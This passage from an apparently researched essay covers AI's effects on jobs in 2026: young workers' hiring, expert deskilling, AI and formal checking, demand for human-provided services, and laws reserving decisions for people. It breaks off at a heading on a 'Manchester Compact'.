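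AI might also train people faster than routine work does. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes Catalini's hope that practice with AI could compress years of experience into months. A trainee could judge 50 fraudulent claims in a week, while a real office might receive only a few in a year. But somebody has to pay for practice that produces nothing to sell. Simulation is also limited, as Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge, because developers who can simulate a task perfectly can also train an AI to do it. Simulated practice therefore works best for the tasks that least need a human checker.

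### Evidence on young workers

Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

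The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The change came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign of extra departures, and was greatest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, as one would expect if AI replaces what juniors learn from books but not what seniors learn on the job.

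None of this proves that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers warn that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring also depend more on method than they did in earlier versions. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

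Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They detected no effect on employment but found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations where people use AI most. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down pay. In contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed while base pay hardly moved. A comparison of whole occupations could easily miss a fall in employment among people in their early twenties, who are a small part of most workforces, but that doesn't explain the disagreement about pay.

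Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring, since it makes juniors harder to train. IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* cites a May 2026 London School of Economics study that found remote work predicted the fall better than AI did. In the ADP data, however, the gap persists after accounting for remote work.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labour market, looked beyond young workers. According to Irwin and Brown's account of the report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the gap arose from employers not hiring rather than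 from layoffs. Similarly, SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that personnel executives see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in vacancies they choose not to fill.

The report's evidence on training is less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A fall of that size would reduce the supply of future experts but not end it. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall.

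These studies all count jobs, so they can't show whether the juniors companies still hire are learning less. It will take years to find out whether today's trainees end up worse at checking AI agents' work.

### Loss of skill among experts

People who are already experts can lose skill much sooner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

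If this happened because doctors had come to rely on the highlighting, it is the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected in plant operators, and it occurred within months. But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. The centres also carried out many more examinations after introducing AI, so doctors may have missed more because they were tired. The result is a good reason to test for lost skill elsewhere, but it doesn't show how common the loss is.

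Whether such a loss matters depends on how people use the AI. A doctor who always has it may need less skill at finding growths unaided, much as few accountants need to do long division. The loss matters, though, if the doctor is supposed to catch what the AI misses.

### AI as the checker

Companies can save experts' time by having AI check AI. Osmani's guide for programmers, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that sends an agent's permission requests to a separate reviewing agent, so a person no longer has to approve each one.

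How well an AI checker works depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 5% of reports wrong and the checker catches 90% of mistakes. If it is equally likely to catch any of them, only 0.5% of reports remain wrong. But suppose half the mistakes come from both systems misreading the policy in the same way. If the checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 2.75% of reports remain wrong. A second checker of the same kind would reduce this only to about 2.5%.

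Catalini, Hui and Wu regard this as a trap, because the insurer sees a clean record of approvals and concludes that it can hand over more work. They assume that systems with similar designs and training share many blind spots, but they don't measure how many. The overlap probably varies a lot. A checker that is built on another company's model, or that can call the garage, is more likely to notice what the agent missed. People share blind spots too, particularly when the same firm trained them.

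An insurer can measure the overlap by having a person examine a random sample of the reports that the AI checker approved. The insurer can then use the ten daily checks in the earlier example to learn how far to trust the checker, which is more useful than correcting an average of half a mistake a day. The people doing these checks still need to know the work well enough to spot mistakes that both AI systems missed.

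### Work that can be checked mechanically

Some work can be checked without an expert. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out that we don't have to understand how an AI system found an answer if we can reliably test the answer. Programmers who delegate a task, for example, increasingly look at evidence the agent can produce, such as automated tests and screenshots, instead of reading all the code, according to Osmani.

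Mathematics has the strongest form of checking. In a language called Lean, an author writes every step of a proof so explicitly that a small, well-tested program can confirm that each one follows from the rules of logic. The program doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof, because it applies fixed rules rather than judging what looks plausible. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, so nobody had to take the AI's reasoning on trust.

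Somebody must still judge whether the AI proved the intended statement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but that statement may differ from what people meant. For example, mathematicians who use Lean usually define any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient but can make a carelessly worded theorem true for the wrong reason. Reading the statement and its definitions takes expertise, but far less time than checking a proof of several hundred pages.

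This problem is much bigger outside mathematics, where people often can't state exactly what they want. An insurer might ask for a proof that its payment program never pays more than the policy limit, but a program that refuses every claim would meet that requirement. The insurer could add that the program must pay all genuine claims, but no proof can establish that a driver is telling the truth about a collision.

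People also have to work out what a correct result means in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic published computer-checked results on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proofs confirmed that the mathematics was right but did not show whether anyone's data was at risk. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the new attack does not break the encryption standards the US government has adopted.

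## The debate in 2026: work that customers want a person to do

Even if machines could do and check every task, customers might still want a person for some of them. Comparative advantage alone guarantees workers only a wage equal to the value of the machine time they save. Work that customers want a person to do could pay more, because building more machines doesn't increase the supply of people. In 2026 economists disagreed about how much work this preference could support.

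### Why customers might prefer a person

Beauty is one reason customers want a person to do the work. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it, and many would care less about an identical ceiling painted by a robot. Some people pay extra for a hand-tailored suit for a similar reason.

People also enjoy watching human achievement. A sprinter is impressive compared with other people, so a faster robot doesn't spoil the race.

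Finally, some people want empathy from someone who feels it. AI systems can often recognise that a person is grieving and reply suitably. But someone who is dying may want the company of a person who is moved by what is happening, and there is no good evidence that any AI system feels anything.

Chess is one of the longest-running tests of this preference, and people still spend more to watch each other play than to watch programs. The human game flourished after machines became the best players, although Garry Kasparov had wondered whether professional tournaments and their sponsors would survive. By late 2022 it was more popular than at any time since 1972, when Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world title.

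However, nobody needs the result of a chess game for anything else, whereas a patient needs a correct diagnosis. Professionals can easily misjudge what their clients are paying for. Many people who once sat down with an accountant now file their taxes with software, which suggests they mainly wanted a correct tax return.

### Imas's argument

In April 2026, the economist Alex Imas argued in *What will be scarce?* that rich countries will spend a growing share of their income on what he calls the relational sector, which is made up of goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having provided them. It includes the work of artists, nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, hotel staff and clergy.

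A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of its tasks. For example, AI might handle a doctor's paperwork and make the diagnosis, leaving the doctor to tell the patient and offer support. If patients pay more to have a doctor do this than to get the same diagnosis from a machine, the doctor still has relational work.

The argument is that as AI makes goods cheaper, people can buy more with the same income, but they don't buy more of everything in proportion. They may eat only a little more food but want much more private tuition or eat out much more often. If a person is part of what makes those things valuable, a larger share of spending goes to work done by people. Firms can't automate the human part without removing what the customer is paying for, so its price also rises relative to everything else.

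Suppose a household spends £2,000 a month, and machine-made goods halve in price. It can now buy the same goods for £800 less. If it spends half the saving on more goods and half on services from people, its budget changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made goods | £1,600 | £1,200 |
| Services from people | £400 | £800 |
| Share spent on people | 20% | 40% |

The household gets 50% more goods than before, although goods take up less of its budget. Similarly, American farming employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat no less.

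Imas expects demand for relational goods to keep growing because part of that demand is competitive. People want things more when others want them and can't have them. In experiments Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a randomly chosen group wouldn't be able to get the product. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone.

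### Does spending on people rise with income?

Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri about how economies moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They estimate that rising incomes caused over 75% of the shift, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. This suggests that people want different things as they get richer, and don't just switch to whatever has become cheap.

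Spending by rich households fits the same pattern. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer has found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labour to produce.

Neither finding shows that customers wanted a person to do the work. For most of this history only people could teach or nurse, so anyone who wanted more teaching had to pay a teacher. The evidence shows that richer people buy more education, but not whether they would mind getting it from a machine.

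Jobs that people still do even though a machine is available are better evidence. In the Economic Innovation Group's *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026), Adam Ozimek points to work that firms could in theory have automated long ago. Imas's main example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff. The company decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per café.

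Imas and Graelin Mandel also tested the preference directly by asking people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Imas concludes that AI work seems reproducible even when only one copy exists. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, a stronger claim than the written figures support.

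The experiment helps explain why people might keep buying human art, but it is weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, which employ far more people. A nurse who sees 30 patients a day isn't exclusive the way a single print is. Demand for human nurses would have to depend on patients valuing a person's attention, which the experiment did not measure.

### Trammell's objection: new things to buy

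Philip Trammell's reply is that people may keep finding new machine-made things to spend their money on. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell accepts that even a mild preference for people could, in principle, give them nearly all the income in the economy. One version of his model describes a person's satisfaction as

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of services provided by people. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, however many a person has. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit brings.

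The number of people limits L, but machines can keep increasing K. If N stays fixed, people eventually have so many goods that they will pay almost nothing for another, and they spend nearly all their money on services from people. If people keep inventing new kinds of goods, N rises too. The table shows the share of spending that goes to people when L is 1 and N starts at 10.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share spent on people if N stays at 10 | Share spent on people if N rises in step with K |
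|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 40 | 33% | 2% |
| 80 | 93% | 1% |

People's taste for human services is the same in both columns, so the outcome depends on how quickly new products appear. Trammell expects AI to invent them quickly.

History gives some support to the view that new inventions will draw spending away from work that customers want a person to do. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unaware that people would invent cars and smartphones, might have predicted that they would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the US economy, and wages in those industries make up less than 0.6%. New alternatives can also reduce a well-loved original product's share of sales. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to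 under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

Trammell adds that human services take up the customer's time. People can't spend an evening at a concert and also do something else with it, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they may not go to the concert even if it is free. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

Imas answers that artisans lost out to factories when most customers could afford only a cheap shirt or chair. Once such things cost almost nothing, people could go back to spending on human work, as billionaires do when they buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell doubts that today's rich are a good guide to future spending. We would learn little about how an American on $40,000 spends money now by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, because so much of what the American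 buys did not exist then.

Patel also pointed out to both economists that billionaires invest most of their wealth instead of spending it. If the people who save the most come to own most of the economy, their tastes will matter more than everyone else's, and some may want more robots rather than more musicians. Imas expects most of them to spend their fortunes eventually, because people usually accumulate wealth to be admired.

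The two economists disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Imas asks where spending and jobs will go in rich countries as goods become cheap, and accepts that labour's share of income may fall, though not to zero. Trammell asks what happens in the long run, and thinks the share will probably approach zero. The services Imas describes employ nearly 50 million Americans today, so they could remain a major employer for decades even if Trammell is right. Trammell also grants that people may always pay at least as much to watch human footballers as to watch robots.

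Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle the matter. They would need to know, for each task in a service, how much more customers would pay to have a person do it.

### What buyers do when they know AI made something

People often say they value human work more than AI work. In research described by Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made less than art labelled as human-made, and placed joint work in between. The difference disappeared when the art had no labels.

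People who say they prefer human work don't always pay more for it. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College and his co-author found that readers rated a story lower when it was labeled as AI-written. But they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

A larger experiment with real money, Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026), found no preference for human work. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games without human help. Across three studies with 1,025 people, buyers stated how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Buyers also offered less for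 games by professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, than for the AI's. The AI had one attempt at each game and could not test it, whereas people had three rounds of changes.

Telling buyers who had designed the games hardly affected the result. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human designers' games when buyers didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the 0.8-cent gap could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the designers had expected their own games to earn more than the AI's, by 9 cents among amateurs and 17 cents among professionals.

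This is strong evidence against relying on a "made by humans" label to sell cheap, anonymous products, but weaker evidence about the rest of the relational sector. The human designers used AI to write the code, so the label meant less than it would on a hand-painted picture. Buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that people might pay more for the work of someone they know, and that the result may not extend to stars in music or books.

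A preference for human work also has little effect if buyers can't tell which work is human-made. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures were human-made and chose a favourite. People tended to believe their favourite was human-made, whether or not it was. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those most positive about it. Art buyers who want human work may therefore need a trustworthy record of who made it.

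### Empathy from AI and from people

Care and therapy employ many more people than art, and AI is already good at writing sympathetic replies. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. Members of the public wrote half of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Each reader saw all the advice labelled as human-written, all of it labelled as AI-written, or none of it labelled, regardless of who had written it.

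In the first experiment, with 641 people, the AI's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. Readers also thought the AI's advice showed a better understanding of the friend's feelings and more desire to help, but they saw no reliable difference in whether the author seemed to share those feelings. Labelling the advice as human or AI made little difference. The AI's advice scored 4.13 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

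These readers were judging advice meant for somebody else, and the human authors weren't counsellors. People may care more about who is replying when the problem is their own. Festor and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants described a difficult situation from their own lives. AI replies made participants feel more heard than human replies did, as long as they believed a person had written the AI replies.

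Rubin and colleagues also had participants share an emotional experience. Participants found the same kind of reply less empathetic if they believed it came from AI, mainly because they thought the AI neither shared their feelings nor cared about them. Many were willing to wait much longer for a person's reply, even though they could have had an AI's immediately.

So AI can write better advice than an ordinary person and still lack something that people want when they are upset. That favours human therapists, but it doesn't show how much people would pay for them. Somebody who would wait an hour for a human reply may still choose a free AI therapist over a human who charges £60 a session. If the AI turned out to be better at relieving depression, insisting on a person could mean staying ill for longer.

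Tastes may also change. People who grow up confiding in AI may not feel that anything is missing, and some may come to admire a piece of music because a machine composed it. Imas suggests that evolution could work against this, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But tastes can change within a generation, much faster than people evolve.

### How many jobs, and at what pay?

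Even if customers continue to prefer people for some work, that preference may not provide enough jobs. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call jobs that depend on this preference "nostalgic", including those of priests and judges. Some people also have moral objections to automating such work, whatever customers prefer. For these jobs to last, customers must be able to tell people from machines, which could be difficult if, for example, a robot priest made small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. Customers must also continue to prefer people when machines do the work as well or better, and have enough income to pay for human work.

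Even if all this holds, wages can fall below what a person needs to live on. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that can't run unless somebody switches on the machines every morning. Human work is essential, but so little is needed that competition for it pushes the wage down to almost nothing. The same could happen to relational work if too many people need jobs in it. In the household example, spending on work done by people doubles. If three times as many people then compete for that work, each earns a third less than before. Lower prices for machine-made goods would offset some of that loss, but rent might not fall.

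Imas rejects the objection that few people are talented enough for this kind of work. He argues that a relational worker doesn't need to be Picasso, as long as customers feel that somebody made the product for them. That may be true of baristas and care workers, but it is less true of chess players and musicians, because recordings and broadcasts let a few stars serve everyone. Even if human chess were very popular in a country, it might support only a handful of professional players there.

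The household example also assumes that the household's income stays at £2,000. If its members lose their jobs, they can't pay for tutors or therapists, however much they would like to. Patel raised the related problem that money workers spend on machine-made goods may not come back to them, because machines don't buy coffee from people.

Past automation suggests that pay may fall before unemployment rises. Imas told Patel that when American telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, the operators found other work, but at lower pay.

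### Why poorer countries may fare differently

Imas's argument works best for rich countries, as he acknowledges, because their residents gain directly from cheaper goods and can spend the savings on one another. Many poorer countries rely on making goods for rich ones. If AI and robots let rich countries make those goods at home, a garment worker in a poorer country could lose her job without her neighbours becoming rich enough to hire her as a carer.

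Relational work is also hard to export, because a nurse or childcare worker usually has to be where the customer is. People in poorer countries could reach the richest customers only by emigrating or by working online, where they would compete most directly with AI.

AI could also help these countries catch up. Imas notes that mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and says that cheap, openly available AI models might spread in the same way. Trammell proposes that governments of poorer countries invest in the companies that stand to gain from AI, or subsidise their citizens to do so. If machine-made goods become much cheaper, even small savings could buy a lot. But a country has to make those investments before it loses its export income, and the poorest countries have the least to invest.

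## The debate in 2026: decisions that a person ought to make

A customer who prefers a human barista enjoys the coffee less if a machine makes it. A defendant whom a machine sends to prison might have a more serious complaint, which is that the court wronged them, even if a good judge would have passed the same sentence. If that complaint is justified, a person ought to do the sentencing, whatever customers or taxpayers prefer. Many people believe this about some decisions, but they give different reasons, and some of those reasons will hold for longer than others as AI improves.

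### Outcomes and process

The usual argument for leaving a decision to a person is based on outcomes, and holds that the person will decide better. For example, a judge may notice that a witness is frightened, and a doctor may know that a patient never finishes a course of tablets. Another argument, based on process, holds that a person ought to decide even if a machine would do it better.

The argument that people should make a decision because they get better results weakens as AI improves, and can eventually favour AI. If a hospital has doctors read scans because doctors are accurate, a more accurate program gives it a reason to use the program instead. The argument that people can explain their decisions has the same weakness. A doctor asked to justify a diagnosis will start with textbook signs, but under further questioning will often fall back on experience or instinct. AI may come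 to give fuller reasons, although it is hard to know whether the reasons it writes are the ones that produced its answer.

Arguments from process don't weaken in this way, but anyone who relies on them has to accept worse results. Suppose a judge decides whether 1,000 defendants should wait for trial in jail and gets 60 of them wrong, while an AI system would get 40 wrong (the figures are invented). Keeping the judge means 20 more mistakes, which is justified only if being judged by a person matters at least a fiftieth as much to each defendant as avoiding a mistake. Even if the AI system made no mistakes, this fraction would rise only to about a seventeenth, because the judge makes only 60. So people who value human judgement highly enough could keep the judge however accurate AI became, without believing that process matters more than everything else. Delay might still change their minds,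 for example if each defendant spent three weeks in jail waiting for the judge when an AI system would decide at once.

The process argument is much weaker for a doctor reading scans, because whether a tumour is there doesn't depend on who looks for it. If a radiologist misses five cancers in every 1,000 patients and an AI system misses two, keeping the radiologist in charge means three more missed cancers, and it is hard to say what the patients get in return. Choosing a treatment is different, because one patient will risk an operation for the chance of a longer life and another won't. But here the process argument supports letting the patient decide, and gives the doctor no special claim to the decision.

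People have to agree on what a just sentence is before they can count a machine's mistakes in sentencing. AI might be more accurate than a judge at predicting who will reoffend, but the judge also has to decide how much weight to give that prediction relative to remorse or mercy, so it will be harder to prove that a machine does the job better.

### Someone to answer for the decision

An AI agent that wrongly refuses an insurance claim can't lose its job or go to prison. Some people conclude that a person should make such decisions, or at least approve them.

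That conclusion is too strong. Courts often hold companies responsible for harm that no individual chose to cause. An insurer could compensate the claimant for its AI agent's mistake, much as a carmaker pays for faulty brakes, and have a manager explain it. Somebody has to answer for the system as a whole, but that doesn't require a person to make every decision.

Putting a person's name on each decision can make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in 2019 that a nominal overseer can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the overseer takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the company that built it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.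 Prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber, although federal investigators also faulted the company for doing too little to keep safety drivers paying attention.

The safety driver was partly to blame, and the demand for accountability still stands despite Elish's objection. But her objection does set a condition, which is that it is fair to blame an overseer only if they had the time, information and authority to change the result. When a claims handler has five minutes for a check that takes twenty, the manager who set the pace is the better person to hold responsible, because the manager meets that condition and the handler doesn't.

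### Judgement by a fellow human

The philosopher John Tasioulas argued in 2023 that there is a kind of solidarity when one human judges another, because both have a rational nature and the chance to exercise it. On this view, a judge who sends someone to prison has to weigh reasons for acting, as the defendant once did, and could imagine being on trial. A machine could reach the same verdict without weighing reasons in this way or being able to imagine itself as the defendant.

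Real courts often fall short of the ideal. A judge who spends two minutes on a bail hearing shows the defendant little solidarity, and judges in many countries have treated some defendants as less than fellow humans. A defender of the argument can reply that courts should do better. If so, courts owe defendants a judge's attention, which defendants don't get when a person merely signs a machine's verdict.

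A defendant who is owed a human judge can presumably decline one, and someone from a group that human judges punish harshly might well choose an automated one. The argument therefore supports a right to a human judge more clearly than it supports a ban on automated judges, unless the public also has a stake in how its courts treat people.

It also applies only when somebody judges another person's conduct. In the claims office, it would cover accusing a driver of fraud but not working out the price of a new door.

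### Decisions that belong to citizens

In a democracy, citizens choose their lawmakers and can dismiss them. An AI system might write laws that served citizens better, by their own standards, than any parliament has. But if citizens could not dismiss the system, they would not be governing themselves, even though its laws served them well.

This argument applies to less human work than one might expect. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, and voters still rule as long as parliament can take that power back. A parliament could delegate power to an AI system on the same terms. A benefits office could run without officials if ministers set its rules and voters could replace the ministers.

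Taking the power back would be difficult, because after 20 years there may be no officials left who know how to assess a claim. Legislators can also become overseers in name only, if they read summaries written by AI and then vote on bills drafted by AI. Self-government requires people who understand the work well enough to change it, which is a reason to keep training some people even if machines do the work better. It is unclear whether citizens could still insist on this training when the economy no longer needs their labour.

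### Which jobs Americans would keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a selection of occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. A separate scale measured whether they thought using AI in a job was inherently wrong, whatever the benefits.

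Participants supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI and 58% with better, cheaper AI. Most of the resistance that disappeared had therefore been about performance. Support for automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. Friis and Riley describe such occupations as a small group, so participants' objections to automating most of the remaining 42% were presumably less absolute.

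The survey matched its participants to the census, but *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings across 940 occupations. That is only about 25 per occupation, so the result for any single job is rough. The same people also answered both versions, and may have felt the researchers expected them to change their minds. Some may not have believed that a machine could ever be a better therapist, in which case their refusal was still partly about performance.

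The public's objections overlap only partly with the philosophers'. Friis and Riley found moral resistance to AI fraud examiners, even though AI can do much of that work, which fits the idea that a person should judge other people's conduct. But clergy, childcare workers and therapists mostly care for people and rarely judge them. Someone could object to a robot nanny without believing in a right to a human decision.

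### What workers want for their own tasks

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about tasks they do on computers in their own jobs, 844 in all. The workers rated how much they would like AI to do each task completely, then placed the task on a five-step scale of human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts also placed the tasks on this scale.

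| Step | The person's involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because AI does the whole task |
| H2 | A little input, which helps AI do its best |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which AI can't complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which AI can't function |

Workers on balance favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free their time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they favoured automating only 17.1%. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers placed 47.5% of tasks higher on the scale than the experts did.

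Shao and colleagues report these steps as the involvement workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively. A worker who chose H4 may have doubted AI's ability and had no wish to stay involved. Interviews conducted with the survey suggest that such doubts were common. About 28% of workers expressed worries about using AI at work. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% missed human qualities in it. The last concern is the closest to an argument from process, and fewer than 5% of all the workers raised it.

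Doubts about AI's ability can quickly become outdated. The experts put only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, mainly at H5. In October 2026, less than 18 months after the survey ended, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

Workers also speak for themselves, not for the people their decisions affect. Editors were the only group that mainly chose H5. This is a good reason to consult editors before automating their work, but it doesn't show that readers have a right to a human editor.

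### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

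A firm can't avoid these rules just by having a person sign off on an automated decision. European data protection authorities say that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score could itself count as the decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

A firm can comply and still let AI decide most cases quickly, as long as few people ask for a review. Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 10,000 claims a day and refuses 500, and a proper human review takes half an hour. Reviewing every decision would take 5,000 hours of work a day. If one refused claimant in ten asks for a review, the insurer needs only 25 hours a day, or about four people. But if every refused claimant had an AI agent that requested a review automatically, the reviews would take 250 hours a day.

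In 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to permit automated decisions under certain conditions. Firms could use them for contracts even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the existing text prohibits such decisions, with limited exceptions. A later EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that an early draft by member states dropped the change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider reform. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still had to negotiate the final law, so the old Article 22 remained in force.

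### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but not that they approve each decision. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These requirements vary with the system's risk and autonomy.

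Companies don't have to comply yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the amended *Article 113* sets the date at 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. A car insurer may never have to comply, because the only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

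A company can provide a stop button however fast its AI system runs. Understanding what the system is doing is harder, because an overseer can read only a sample of its decisions. The overseer must also "remain aware" of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains as too much trust in AI's output. Awareness may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator often followed the computer's wrong advice even though they knew the instruments were right. To find out whether oversight works, an inspector would have to plant errors and count how many the overseers catch.

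Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person takes five minutes, checking 1,000 identifications a day needs about 167 hours of work, so people can't confirm identifications as fast as the system makes them. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, where someone can lose their freedom because of a wrong identification.

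### Laws that reserve work for people

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Under the law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation.

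Under this law, the supply of therapy depends on how many hours therapists work, however fast AI becomes. The law therefore protects jobs more firmly than the European rules do. Its supporters argued mainly from outcomes, saying that unqualified AI could harm patients. They would need another argument if trials showed that AI treated depression better than therapists. The ban also does little about people who confide in a general chatbot not sold as therapy.

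California has reserved one decision, rather than a whole occupation, for people. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional there may refuse cover because a treatment isn't medically necessary. AI can still approve claims immediately. Requiring a person only when a claim may be refused limits the cost of review and covers the decisions where a mistake does most harm to the patient.

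But a doctor's approval can become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and the software involved was simpler than today's AI. Still, a law that requires a human decision achieves little unless it also ensures that the person has time to make it. Laws rarely set a minimum time, perhaps because the right amount varies so much between cases.

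### The proposed Manchester Compact

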